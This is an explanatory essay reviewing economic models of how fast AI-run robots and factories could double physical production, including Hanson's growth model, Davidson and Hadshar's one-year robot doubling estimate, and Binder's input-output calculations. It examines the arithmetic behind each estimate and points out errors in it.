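# Industrial explosion models: how fast AI-run robots could multiply physical production on Earth and in space

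## What an industrial explosion is and what a doubling time measures

An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production that would begin once robots and factories could build more robots and factories without human labour. The idea starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. AGI could do office work and also operate the machinery that makes more machinery. Several published estimates suggest that production would then double about every year, and some suggest every few months, compared with more than twenty years for the world economy today.

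As of late 2026, AI systems prove long-open mathematical conjectures, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But AI systems do not yet run factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) judged them in August "not close to AGI", and the robots Binder describes fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

### Why labour holds growth back

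A workshop with a hundred lathes and a hundred machinists would gain almost nothing from a second hundred lathes, because nobody would be there to run them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that whole economies face the same limit. However cheap machines become, nobody can manufacture workers, so there is little point in building extra factories that would stand idle. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

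Economists express the same idea with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a review of the theory, puts the elasticity between labour and capital at no more than one today. At that level, labour limits output because it is the scarcer input. Lasting growth then has to come from technology that lets each worker do more, and that technology has advanced at roughly 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

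For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who produced more and had more ideas. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, dates the end of this loop to the late nineteenth century, when the demographic transition (the shift to smaller families) meant that more output no longer brought more workers. Growth then stopped accelerating and became steadier.

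AI that could do human work would restore the feedback loop between output and labour, because an economy can turn its output into chips and robots much faster than it could ever raise children to working age. Labour would then be "accumulable", the term *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses for anything an economy can increase by reinvesting.

### What has to copy itself

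No single robot needs to build another robot. What has to reproduce is the whole set of mines, smelters, chip plants, power stations, machine tools and robots, and this is what self-replication means in the industrial case. Trammell and Korinek write the process as one line:

dK/dt = sAK − dep·K

K is the stock of physical capital (factories, machines, vehicles, power plants and other things built for production), s is the share of output used to build more capital, and dep is the share of capital that wears out each year. A is how much new capital a unit of capital can produce in a year or, in their phrase, "how many machines a machine can build per year". The equation has no term for workers.

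The claim also covers only the making of capital goods, so the rest of the economy need not be automated. If consumer services still depend on people, consumption can lag behind while the stock of machines multiplies. Binder likewise concludes that how fast the machine economy can grow does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. This narrower scope makes the claim somewhat easier to believe than "AI does everything".

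### From growth rate to doubling time

Divide that equation by K and the growth rate is g = sA − dep. A quantity growing continuously at rate g reaches e^(gt) times its starting size after t years. It has doubled when e^(gT) = 2, which gives

T = 0.69 / g

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A continuous rate of 0.69 a year therefore means a doubling every year. Official statistics use year-on-year percentages, which run a little higher than the continuous rate: growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 0.26, and doubles the total in 2.6 years.

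Doubling time differs from payback time, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a set of machines takes one year to make new machines of equal value. Its payback time is one year, which is also how long the stock would take to double if the new machines sat idle. If each new machine instead starts making more machines as soon as it is finished, the stock grows at a rate of g = 1 per year. It then doubles in 0.69 years, a little over eight months, and grows 2.7-fold by the end of the year.

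Wear and consumption lengthen the doubling time. If the owners of those machines reinvest half the output and 5% of the stock wears out each year, g falls to 0.45 and the doubling time rises to 18 months. A construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a new plant and its first output, lengthens it further.

The payback time of a single machine helps an investor decide whether to buy it, but it can badly understate how long industry as a whole would take to double. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Multiplying that by 0.69 would suggest that the robots could double every month. Yet Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year for the whole automated economy, using US accounts of what each industry buys from the others. One reason for the gap is that the economy has to copy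 much more than the robot, including factories, steel, electricity and machine tools, and most of those take longer to earn back their cost. The other is that labour costs $30 an hour while workers are scarce, and large numbers of robots would end that scarcity.

### Today's doubling times, and what authors count

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, the economy would double in about 23 years.

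The number of industrial robots grows faster. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 2,439,543 at work in 2018 in its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). That was 15% more than the year before, which implies about 2.1 million in 2017. The federation's *Record of 4 Million Robots Working in Factories Worldwide* gives 4,281,585 for 2023, so the stock doubled in six years, which is the usual reference point in the literature. Growth has since slowed, with the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reporting 5 million robots in 2025, up 9%. The latest doubling to that total took about seven years, and at 9% a year the next would take eight. Because people still build and install these robots, the trend measures how fast the present economy adds them and can't be used to estimate how fast robots could build more robots themselves.

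The literature measures growth in at least four quantities: gross domestic product (GDP), physical output, the number of robots, and energy. Economists mostly use GDP or its world total. Erdil and Besiroglu, for instance, call growth "explosive" when measured world product exceeds its previous peak by 30% within a year. Binder tracks physical output and chooses not to convert it into GDP. GDP weights each good by its price, and in an automated economy manufactured goods would become so cheap that a vast increase in their number might add little to GDP compared with expensive human services. Davidson, writing with Rose Hadshar, estimates how quickly the number of robots could double. Authors who look beyond Earth often measure energy instead, up to the Sun's entire output.

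These measures can diverge for years. A robot industry that makes up 1% of an economy and doubles annually adds only 1% to the total in its first year, and needs between six and seven doublings to match the size of the original economy. Ranking published doubling times for robots alongside those for output would therefore be misleading.

### Two starting points in economic theory

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a growth rate for an economy with machine workers in 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard growth model and lets machines do human jobs at the price of the computers they run on. Steady growth in the model is

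g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35% a year, a halving every two years). The inputs' weights in production are 0.25 for labour (α), 0.5 for ordinary capital (β) and 0.02 for computers (γ). The formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, a doubling in 16 years. When machines can do human jobs, labour's weight moves to computers, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27. The numerator grows fivefold, the denominator halves, and growth jumps to 45% a year, a doubling in 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human, with a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

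Hanson calls these parameters conservative, and the model does give diminishing returns to all inputs taken together. But it also makes the generous assumptions that capital never wears out and that new capital appears instantly. The doubling time is also sensitive to the input weights, and drops below six months if they are raised by a fifth.

Nearly all of the acceleration to 45% comes from applying Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, to the workforce. If computer prices stay constant in the same formula, growth with machine workers is only 4.3%, the figure the model started with. The prices of a robot's motors and steel, or of a power station, do not halve every two years, so Hanson's paper is a weak guide to the speed of physical production, though it did show early that an ordinary model produces very fast growth once machines can fill human jobs. It also cites a projection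 from historical trends, with wide uncertainty, that the world economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

Trammell and Korinek make a stronger case in their review, because the growth they describe doesn't depend on falling prices. In their simplest case, machines substitute perfectly for workers, and output is AK (technology times capital) plus whatever people still contribute. Even if A stays fixed, capital produces more capital and output grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on A and on the share of output people reinvest. If A improves, growth speeds up. For example, the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second.

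Land, minerals and other resources that nobody can build could limit growth. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource that earns 5% of income, slightly more than natural resources earn now. Growth then cannot accelerate without limit, and without new technology it would eventually stop. If technology improves at a steady rate, long-run growth equals that rate divided by the share of income earned by whatever investment cannot multiply. Today that includes labour, and the share is about 67%, so technology growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 1.5%. After automation the share falls to 5%, and the same 1% supports growth of 20%, which doubles output in under four years. This assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce resources. If they cannot, the fixed resource eventually caps output, although they doubt that output would reach the cap in the foreseeable future.

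Automating research alone has a less certain effect on growth than automating production, which the authors say changes growth "robustly". New ideas get harder to find, and on one widely used estimate of how much harder, automated research would raise long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

### The dispute with mainstream forecasts

Most economists do not expect an industrial explosion. *AI Industrial Takeoff* sums up the common forecast as "a few percentage points at best", citing the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. Binder objects that the best-known forecast, about 1% added to US GDP over a decade, essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. Such forecasts mainly estimate what AI adds while people still do most of the work, whereas explosion models describe what happens once people no longer have to. A forecaster who accepts every equation above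 can still predict 1% if they doubt that full automation will arrive in the forecast period.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that "weak links" limit the explosion. A weak link is an essential task that machines do badly or not at all, so it holds back the rest of production, as labour does now. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the released workers can learn the remaining task and that somebody automates it before production has grown 20-fold.

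The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is more sceptical still, and doubts sustained growth of 30% a year even with AI workers that match people in every respect. It argues, among other things, that growth in models of self-building capital eventually fades if returns to capital diminish even slightly. That is true, but the fading can take a long time. Suppose output rises with capital to the power 0.95, which corresponds to the 5% resource share above. After capital has grown a thousandfold, a doubling time that began at one year has lengthened to about 17 months.

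Its other main argument is that production has to end in somebody's consumption. Owners who spent all their income on more machines would end up with unused industrial capacity. This argument applies more strongly to GDP than to physical output such as tonnes of steel. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output anyway to keep up with one another, but this is a guess about rivalry and does not come from the model.

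Current data do not support the optimists. Trammell and Korinek find that growth is not rising and that capital and labour still complement each other. Unfinished work by one of the two has found little sign of a take-off in the supply chains for robots and computers. Trammell and Korinek add that if research is automated first, the theory predicts almost no warning in the statistics. After reviewing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they caution against putting much confidence in that estimate.

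## Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a one-year robot doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that robots able to build more robots would at first double in number about once a year. "Robots" here means all machines that move or shape things under AI control, not just humanoid robots. The estimate assumes the physical technology of 2025, run by cheap and abundant AI. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group, and published the paper in May 2025 as a rough research note to get feedback, with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

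### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and to be slower than it at first. Office work produces documents and screen recordings that an AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Robots also take longer to copy than software. A company can run millions of copies of a newly trained AI system at once, but it would need years to build millions of copies of even a perfect humanoid robot.

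Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct them. Workers would carry phones or wear cameras so that AI could advise each of them in real time, and AI would also improve the running of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors: 2 from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from moving office workers into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round down to about 10. In the version posted on a forum, *The industrial explosion*, the tenfold rise takes "a few years".

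The evidence for these factors is thin. The factor of 2 for better workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, which imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. That calculation assumes a bell curve. One reader objected online that this rules out a few workers being many times better than the rest. Another replied that measured output in most jobs does look like a bell curve, and that long tails are clear only in elite knowledge work. The reply seems right for bricklaying or assembly. The factor of 2 for extra workers has weaker support. Another reader pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce could not double even if every office worker joined it. Many office workers would probably prefer unemployment benefits.

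None of the three factors adds machines, either. In a standard production function where labour earns half of income, quadrupling effective labour with the same equipment only doubles output. Better management could triple that, for a sixfold rise in total. A tenfold rise would require new factories, so it would have to wait until people built them.

In the second stage, robots take over physical work. Many would be humanoid at first because today's equipment suits human bodies, but designers would later drop that constraint. Once robots can do every physical task, the feedback loop no longer needs human labor. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines might double in days. Several readers thought a superintelligent AI would skip the robot factories and go straight to this stage. Davidson and Hadshar say none of the stages is inevitable, since people may choose to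 stop.

### What American factories earn on their capital

The one-year figure belongs to the start of the robot-factory stage, and Davidson and Hadshar reach it in two ways. One compares the physical capital in American manufacturing with the value that manufacturing adds in a year, meaning its sales minus the materials, parts and services it buys. In 2022 US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis:

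5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

If factories could turn all of that value into more factories, they would produce their own worth in about two years.

The note gives figures in "bn" that must be in trillions, though this doesn't change the ratio. Its summary table also inverts the fraction, dividing value added by capital, which would give a doubling time of under six months. The worked example correctly divides capital by value added, so a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion a year takes two years to double.

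The two-year figure is strictly a payback time. With no construction lag, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time is about 17 months. With a one-year lag, the growth rate g must satisfy g·e^g = 0.48, so g is about 0.34 and the doubling time is about two years, close to the payback time. These figures don't allow for wear.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though they cite Tesla's Shanghai plant as one that took less. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would have to do that work, and those robots would have to be built too. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. Finally, they suppose that superhumanly good management could cut the doubling time by a factor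 of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year. They settle on "roughly 1 year or less".

The two-year doubling time comes from data, but the step from two years to one is mostly a judgement about management. Davidson and Hadshar start from the gains they expect in the first stage, a factor of 2 from better workers and 3 from better-managed firms, and scale the product of 6 down because factories are hard to build quickly. But better workers raise output per worker, and the doubling time depends on output per dollar of machinery. A careful machinist can get more out of a lathe, but a smelter's output is limited by its furnace. Round-the-clock operation is also a weak reason to expect faster doubling, because steelworks, refineries and chip plants, which tie up a great deal of capital, already run day and night. Without the management factor, this method supports a doubling time of about two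 years.

The estimate also covers only part of what has to copy itself. Factories buy ore, electricity and freight from industries whose capital is not in the $5.4 trillion. The ratio would hold for the whole chain only if mines, power grids and railways added as much value per dollar of capital as factories do, but power grids and railways need more capital per dollar of output. Binder's estimate covers the whole chain and is still "roughly annual doubling", according to Forethought's July 2026 interview with Binder, *How fast is post AGI growth*. This gives the one-year figure some support, though the two estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting this method.

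### A robot that pays for itself in five months

For their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that self-replicating humanoid robots drop from the sky tomorrow. The robots can do any physical task a person can, cost what humanoid robots cost now, and have AI directing them as well as the most productive workers direct themselves. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot works three times the hours and is twice as productive, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, and the authors take $100,000:

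100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months

This fraction is also inverted in the summary table. The payback time is proportional to the robot's price. A $30,000 robot would pay for itself in a little over six weeks, much as in Binder's similar calculation, and a $150,000 robot in seven and a half months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider the five-month estimate too simplistic, mainly because of the cost of factories. Today's price of a robot includes something like rent for the factory that made it, spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the owners have to build a second set of factories in that year, and the factory part of the cost rises tenfold. For a two-year doubling, it rises fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar judge that a robot could just about cover that cost because it does six times as much work in two years as in five months, though the correct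 figure is 4.8 (24 months divided by five).

If the entire $100,000 is factory cost, doubling in T years raises it to $100,000 × 10/T, while the robot earns $240,000 × T in that time. The two amounts are equal, and the robot breaks even, when T is about two years. This is the worst case, because part of the price is materials and wages, which do not rise in this way. If factory cost is half the price, the break-even time is about 19 months, and if it is a fifth, about 13 months.

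Doubling the robots faster also requires building factories faster. A new factory normally takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling the robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, 50 times faster than now. The 50-fold figure looks exaggerated. Five months is about 22 weeks, so a builder who used half of that time for construction would need to work five to ten times faster, which is still far beyond normal practice.

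With both corrections, the estimate becomes one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it again by assuming that human cognitive labour makes up half the cost of a robot and that AI would do this work almost for free. That brings the estimate back to "about 1 year or less". They are right to give this method less weight than the one based on manufacturing capital, because the $240,000 reflects wages that hold only while workers are scarce, and the share assigned to cognitive labour is a guess.

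### One year or a few

The note gives its result inconsistently. The main text puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", but the appendix concludes that it is "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix gives this longer estimate just after listing reasons to expect the faster end of the range. These include that people would still be helping to build robots, and that existing factories, such as car plants, could switch to making robots, so new factories wouldn't be needed straight away.

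Davidson and Hadshar also point out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. This precedent supports a doubling time of two years better than one, and it comes from small industries that drew workers, steel and money from a much larger economy. Humanoid robots would start in the same position, with fewer than 100,000 ever made by the time of the note, and their first several doublings could be fast even if people did most of the work. Those doublings would be weak evidence of how fast a whole industrial system can copy itself. On that question, the two calculations together support a range of one to two years, with one year as the more optimistic end.

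One reader proposed a limit that neither calculation includes, based on the time a solar panel takes to collect as much energy as its manufacture used. If that takes about a year and solar panels power the factories, the supply of panels cannot double in less than about eight months, even if all their energy goes into making more panels. Others replied that this limit comes from present-day panels rather than from physics, since duckweed doubles within days on sunlight, and that fusion might replace solar anyway. The limit is therefore serious for the first few doublings but much less relevant to later ones.

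### Why each doubling might be faster than the last

If technology didn't change, robots would multiply at a constant rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the rate to rise because robots would become cheaper to make. They rely on the experience curve, the observed fall in a product's cost as its cumulative production rises. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same effort yields twice as many robots, and the growth rate doubles. They conclude from other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

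Call that number of doublings n. Each doubling then takes r = 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the time for all of them together is a geometric series:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

| Doublings of the robot stock per doubling of the growth rate | Length of the second doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold (ten doublings) | Time for all doublings, without limits |
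|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| No learning | 12 months | 10 years | never ends |

The last column describes infinitely many robots after two, five or eight years. That is physically impossible, so the useful question is how long growth can follow the curve before something stops it. The thousandfold column is a better guide. In the middle case, learning cuts the time to a thousandfold increase from ten years to 4.4. The length of the first doubling matters about as much, because every entry in the table scales with it. If the first doubling takes two years instead of one, the middle case needs nearly nine years to reach a thousandfold increase, which is close to the ten years needed with a one-year doubling time and no learning.

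### How well the experience curves support this

The range of one to five summarises very different estimates. Davidson and Hadshar take several from Nagy and colleagues (2013): 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for each halving of cost in hardware industries, 2 to 5 in a mostly electrical group, 1 to 10 in chemicals and 2 to 10 in energy. They take others from Bloom and colleagues (2020): 3 for the economy as a whole, 2 to 10 for farming and 0.2 for computer chips, though they set the chip figure aside as an outlier. The only figure for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data.

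Their summary thus leaves out the slow end of energy and chemicals, which a self-copying industry needs. At ten doublings per halving, the series adds up to 15 years instead of five. The numbers from Bloom and colleagues also relate falling costs to cumulative research spending, not to units produced, so they apply only if research on robots doubles every time the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar find this roughly reasonable, because twice as many robots would provide twice as much data and twice as many chances to experiment.

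A deeper difficulty is that production and time rose together in the historical data. While an industry spent years doubling its output, scientists elsewhere improved materials and customers reported faults. An industry that doubled every few months would have much less time between doublings to benefit from these improvements and reports. AI might make up for this by doing research much faster, but the historical data cannot show that it would.

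Davidson and Hadshar raise the most important caveat, which is that their calculation covers only robots. A self-copying industry also needs factories, machine tools and infrastructure, and if one of these improves slowly and has no substitute, it could hold back the rest. For example, if robots make up half the cost of what has to copy itself and become almost free, while the other half never gets cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half, and a one-year doubling time can't drop below six months. If the part that never gets cheaper is a fifth of the cost, the minimum doubling time is about ten weeks. The acceleration in the table therefore requires nearly everything to get cheaper together.

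Davidson and Hadshar extend their curve up to Earth's energy limit, which they put at 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. Over that increase, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days with slow learning, a few hours with medium learning and less than a second with fast learning. No factory will copy itself in under a second, so at least the fast case extends the curve well past the point where it is meaningful.

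Starting the count at 100,000 humanoids also overstates how many doublings remain. Humanoid robots start from almost nothing, but power stations, mines and factories already exist in enormous numbers and have far fewer doublings left. Davidson and Hadshar see room for world energy use to grow by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. Over that range, a one-year doubling time would shrink to between two and a half and five weeks with middling learning, or to two or three months with slow learning, which is still extraordinarily fast but far slower than doubling in hours.

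Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take this as evidence that machines complex enough to rebuild an economy might eventually double in days or weeks. One reader noted that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. But flies and rats live on food that other organisms have made, and they do not have to build mines or chip plants.

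### Would a superintelligence learn faster?

The longest exchange in the forum comments was about whether an experience curve drawn from human industry applies to superintelligent AI. One reader expected such an AI to need fewer doublings for each halving of cost, because it would learn more from every robot it built. One author agreed that it would learn more, perhaps ten times as much, but treated this as a one-off gain. The AI would reach the same doubling time with 10 billion robots that people would reach with 100 billion, and costs would then fall along the same curve as before.

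With three doublings per halving, a one-off tenfold gain cuts the doubling time by a factor of about 2.2, from a year to five and a half months. A permanently steeper curve would eventually shorten it far more. The reader defended the idea of a steeper curve with the example of a rope bridge. Ancient builders might have needed a thousand failed attempts to get one right, while modern engineers, with physics and accurate measurements, can do it the first time. The engineers therefore learn vastly more per bridge. The author granted that a superintelligence might find similarly better ways of developing technology, which could look like either a very large one-off gain or a steeper curve.

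Neither of them had data that could settle this. The bridge example shows that understanding can replace trial and error, but this works best where the physics is already known. Engineers often discover wear, contamination and rare faults in a new production line only by running it.

### Raw materials

The acceleration model leaves out resource limits. Davidson and Hadshar think these limits probably will not constrain growth, because shortages have never capped GDP growth in the past. People used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. One reader answered that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where the supply of land held growth down. The historical claim is therefore too strong for the period before the industrial era. Industrial economies have grown by only a few per cent a year, so their record offers little evidence about whether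 mines could double their output in a single year.

Another reader made the same point by arguing that energy and ore prices would soar if robot factories suddenly needed far more of both. High prices would also encourage more mining, so this is an argument for a slower start more than for a fixed ceiling. Davidson and Hadshar add that the human body consists of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so a capable robot need not contain anything rare. That is true of the technological limit, but the first robot factories would still need copper, magnets and very pure silicon for their motors and chips.

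### The January 2026 conversation

Davidson returned to the subject in January 2026, in a conversation with his colleague, the philosopher Will MacAskill, on Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*. In the episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they keep the three stages but call the later two "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". They discuss a case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources impose. Weekly doubling matches the eventual speed in the 2025 note, which gives an initial doubling time of about a year.

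They also argue that the case for recursive self-improvement, in which a technology helps build its own successor, is stronger for physical industry than for software. This is compatible with the note, in which industry starts later and moves more slowly. It also fits Trammell and Korinek's view that automating production is the surer route to faster growth. One listener welcomed the distinction but said the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains, not design. If so, AI that designs better robots would speed up manufacturing less than AI that can equip a factory quickly.

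Much of the episode is about how a fast doubling time would affect the balance of power. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in building up industry, which could let them win the industrial race even if they lost the race to AGI. They also suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double. However, the comparison overstates the larger country's lead if it doubled its output by making more of the same machines, because historically technology also improved over those 30 years.

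The discussion also covered whether very capable AI would make prices less important for running an economy, which could favour states that plan centrally. A listener objected that an AI could probably take over only one function of prices, which is helping to calculate how many resources a table or a chair requires. Prices also show what people want and how much they would give up for it, and an AI would find that much harder to learn by observation. The objection has less force for an industry that mostly makes machines for itself, because the planner already knows what the industry needs.

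## Binder's input-output model of a fully automated economy

Binder's model counts the mines, power stations, roads and construction equipment that factories depend on, which Davidson and Hadshar's main calculation does not. It calculates how fast the factories and everything supporting them could together reproduce themselves. Binder set out the model in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, and revised the figures on 9 May to make the costs of robots and computing more realistic. His August article for general readers presents the main finding, that the whole system could double about once a year.

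### An economy with two industries

A hypothetical automated economy makes only steel and machines. Making $100 million of machines uses up $50 million of steel. The steelworks need $2 of machines for every dollar of steel they produce a year, and the machine shops need $1 of machines for every dollar of machines they produce a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose this economy owns $200 million of machines, half in each industry. The steelworks produce $50 million of steel a year, which is what the machine shops need to make $100 million of machines. Of these new machines, $20 million worth replace worn-out ones and $80 million worth expand the stock. The stock grows at a rate of 0.4 a year (80/200) and doubles in about 1.7 years (0.69/0.4), provided the new machines are split equally between the two industries.

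The economy grows more slowly with any other split. With $150 million of machines in the steelworks and $50 million in the machine shops, steel piles up unused and the shops make only $50 million of machines a year, $30 million more than wear out. With the split reversed, the shops have plenty of machines but only enough steel to make $50 million of new ones a year. Growth drops to 0.15 a year in both cases.

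Longer working hours raise growth more than proportionally. If every machine did twice as much work in a year and wore out no faster, the economy would make $200 million worth of machines, leaving $180 million for expansion, and growth would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

### From two industries to 398

The same bookkeeping works for any number of industries. Let v be the list of all their yearly outputs. If nobody consumes anything, output can only serve as inputs for other industries, replace worn-out capital or add new capital:

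v = Av + Dv + gBv

which rearranges to

(I − A − D)v = gBv

A and D are tables. A lists what each industry uses up per dollar of output, and D lists what it needs to replace wear. B gives the stock of buildings and equipment each industry must own per dollar of yearly output. I is the identity matrix, so Iv is v. In the steel example, A has a single entry, the 50 cents of steel in each dollar of machines. B holds the $2 and the $1 of machines, D is a tenth of B, and v is $50 million of steel and $100 million of machines.

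The last term accounts for growth. Watkins derives it in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis* from the rule that an economy needs capital equal to B times its output, so any increase in output requires new capital equal to B times the increase. An economy growing at rate g increases its output by gv each year.

The solution for g is called the Von Neumann growth rate. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes it as the largest growth factor a system can sustain when the output of every good has to keep up with its use as an input. If every industry depends on every other, at least indirectly, a standard theorem about tables without negative entries guarantees that only one growth rate is compatible with a possible mix of industries.

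Real economies don't quite meet that condition, since steelworks, for example, don't need greeting cards. *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution* (Szyld 1985) proved that balanced growth is possible under a looser condition, in which each industry relies on all the others for either its current inputs or its capital. Where even this fails, the result depends on how fast separate groups of industries could grow on their own. *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil 1966) encountered this problem in developing a method for American tables from 1919 to 1947. If a self-sufficient group of industries could outgrow the rest of the economy, the calculation would return that group's growth rate, even if the group made only a single product, such as rabbits. This is not a serious worry for Binder's result, because the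 industries that dominate it, such as construction, machinery and metals, are ones that an expanding economy needs.

### The American data

Binder fills in the tables with official US figures for 2017, the latest year with full detail. The Bureau of Economic Analysis records what 402 industries buy from one another, and Binder uses the 398 that have a matching product category. For capital, he combines the bureau's figures on the equipment and structures each industry owns with a breakdown into about 60 asset types, then matches each type to the industry that makes it. Equipment loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%. He adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

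Binder takes plant utilization from a Census Bureau survey in which manufacturers report how much they could produce at full capacity with their present shifts, and how much they could sustain in a national emergency with no limits on working hours. Binder adds a theoretical maximum at which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. If labour cost nothing, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year at today's utilization, 0.85 at emergency utilization and 1.38 at the theoretical maximum.

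A rough check suggests that the lowest of these figures is plausible. Kogelschatz's *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption* treats consumption of about 90% of income and growth of about 3% a year as realistic for an ordinary economy. In the simplest version of the model, growth is proportional to the share of income invested, so investing all income instead of 10% would raise growth to about 30% a year. Binder's 0.61 is about twice as high because his economy also drops industries that contribute little to growth and expands those that contribute most.

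### The cost of replacing workers

Labour would not be free, because the economy would have to build the robots and data centres that replaced people, so Binder adds these as two more industries. His central estimate is that a mass-produced robot body would cost $30,000. Since a robot can work around the clock, it replaces about four full-time workers, who would together cost $280,000 a year. Replacing each dollar of yearly manual wages therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robot.

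The AI that controls the robots runs in data centres, along with the AI that replaces office staff. Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that, and costs $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Because people work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one server running all year can replace about 130 workers. The data centre therefore costs 5 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces.

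At emergency utilization, these costs reduce growth from 0.85 to 0.79 a year, at which rate the economy doubles every ten and a half months. Making robots accounts for 1.4% of the economy's output, and running data centres accounts for 0.5%. In the August article, Binder concludes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

Growth in Binder's model depends substantially on the cost of robots and computing. Making them ten times as expensive reduces growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. In the central case, replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes 15 cents of robots and computers, which is small compared with the roughly $2.10 of ordinary capital that American manufacturers use for every dollar of value they add. At ten times the cost, it takes $1.50, which is a large addition to that capital.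 Growth would still be more than ten times faster than today's, so the broader conclusion that full automation would greatly speed up growth still holds.

The tenfold case also covers only part of the uncertainty about computing. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so human-level work could need far more than ten times the central estimate. But the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, so high initial costs might delay fast growth by a few years without ruling it out.

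### From 0.79 to 0.32

The table shows how Binder's growth rates fall as he adds more costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Growth rate per year | Today's utilization | Emergency utilization | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
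| With construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

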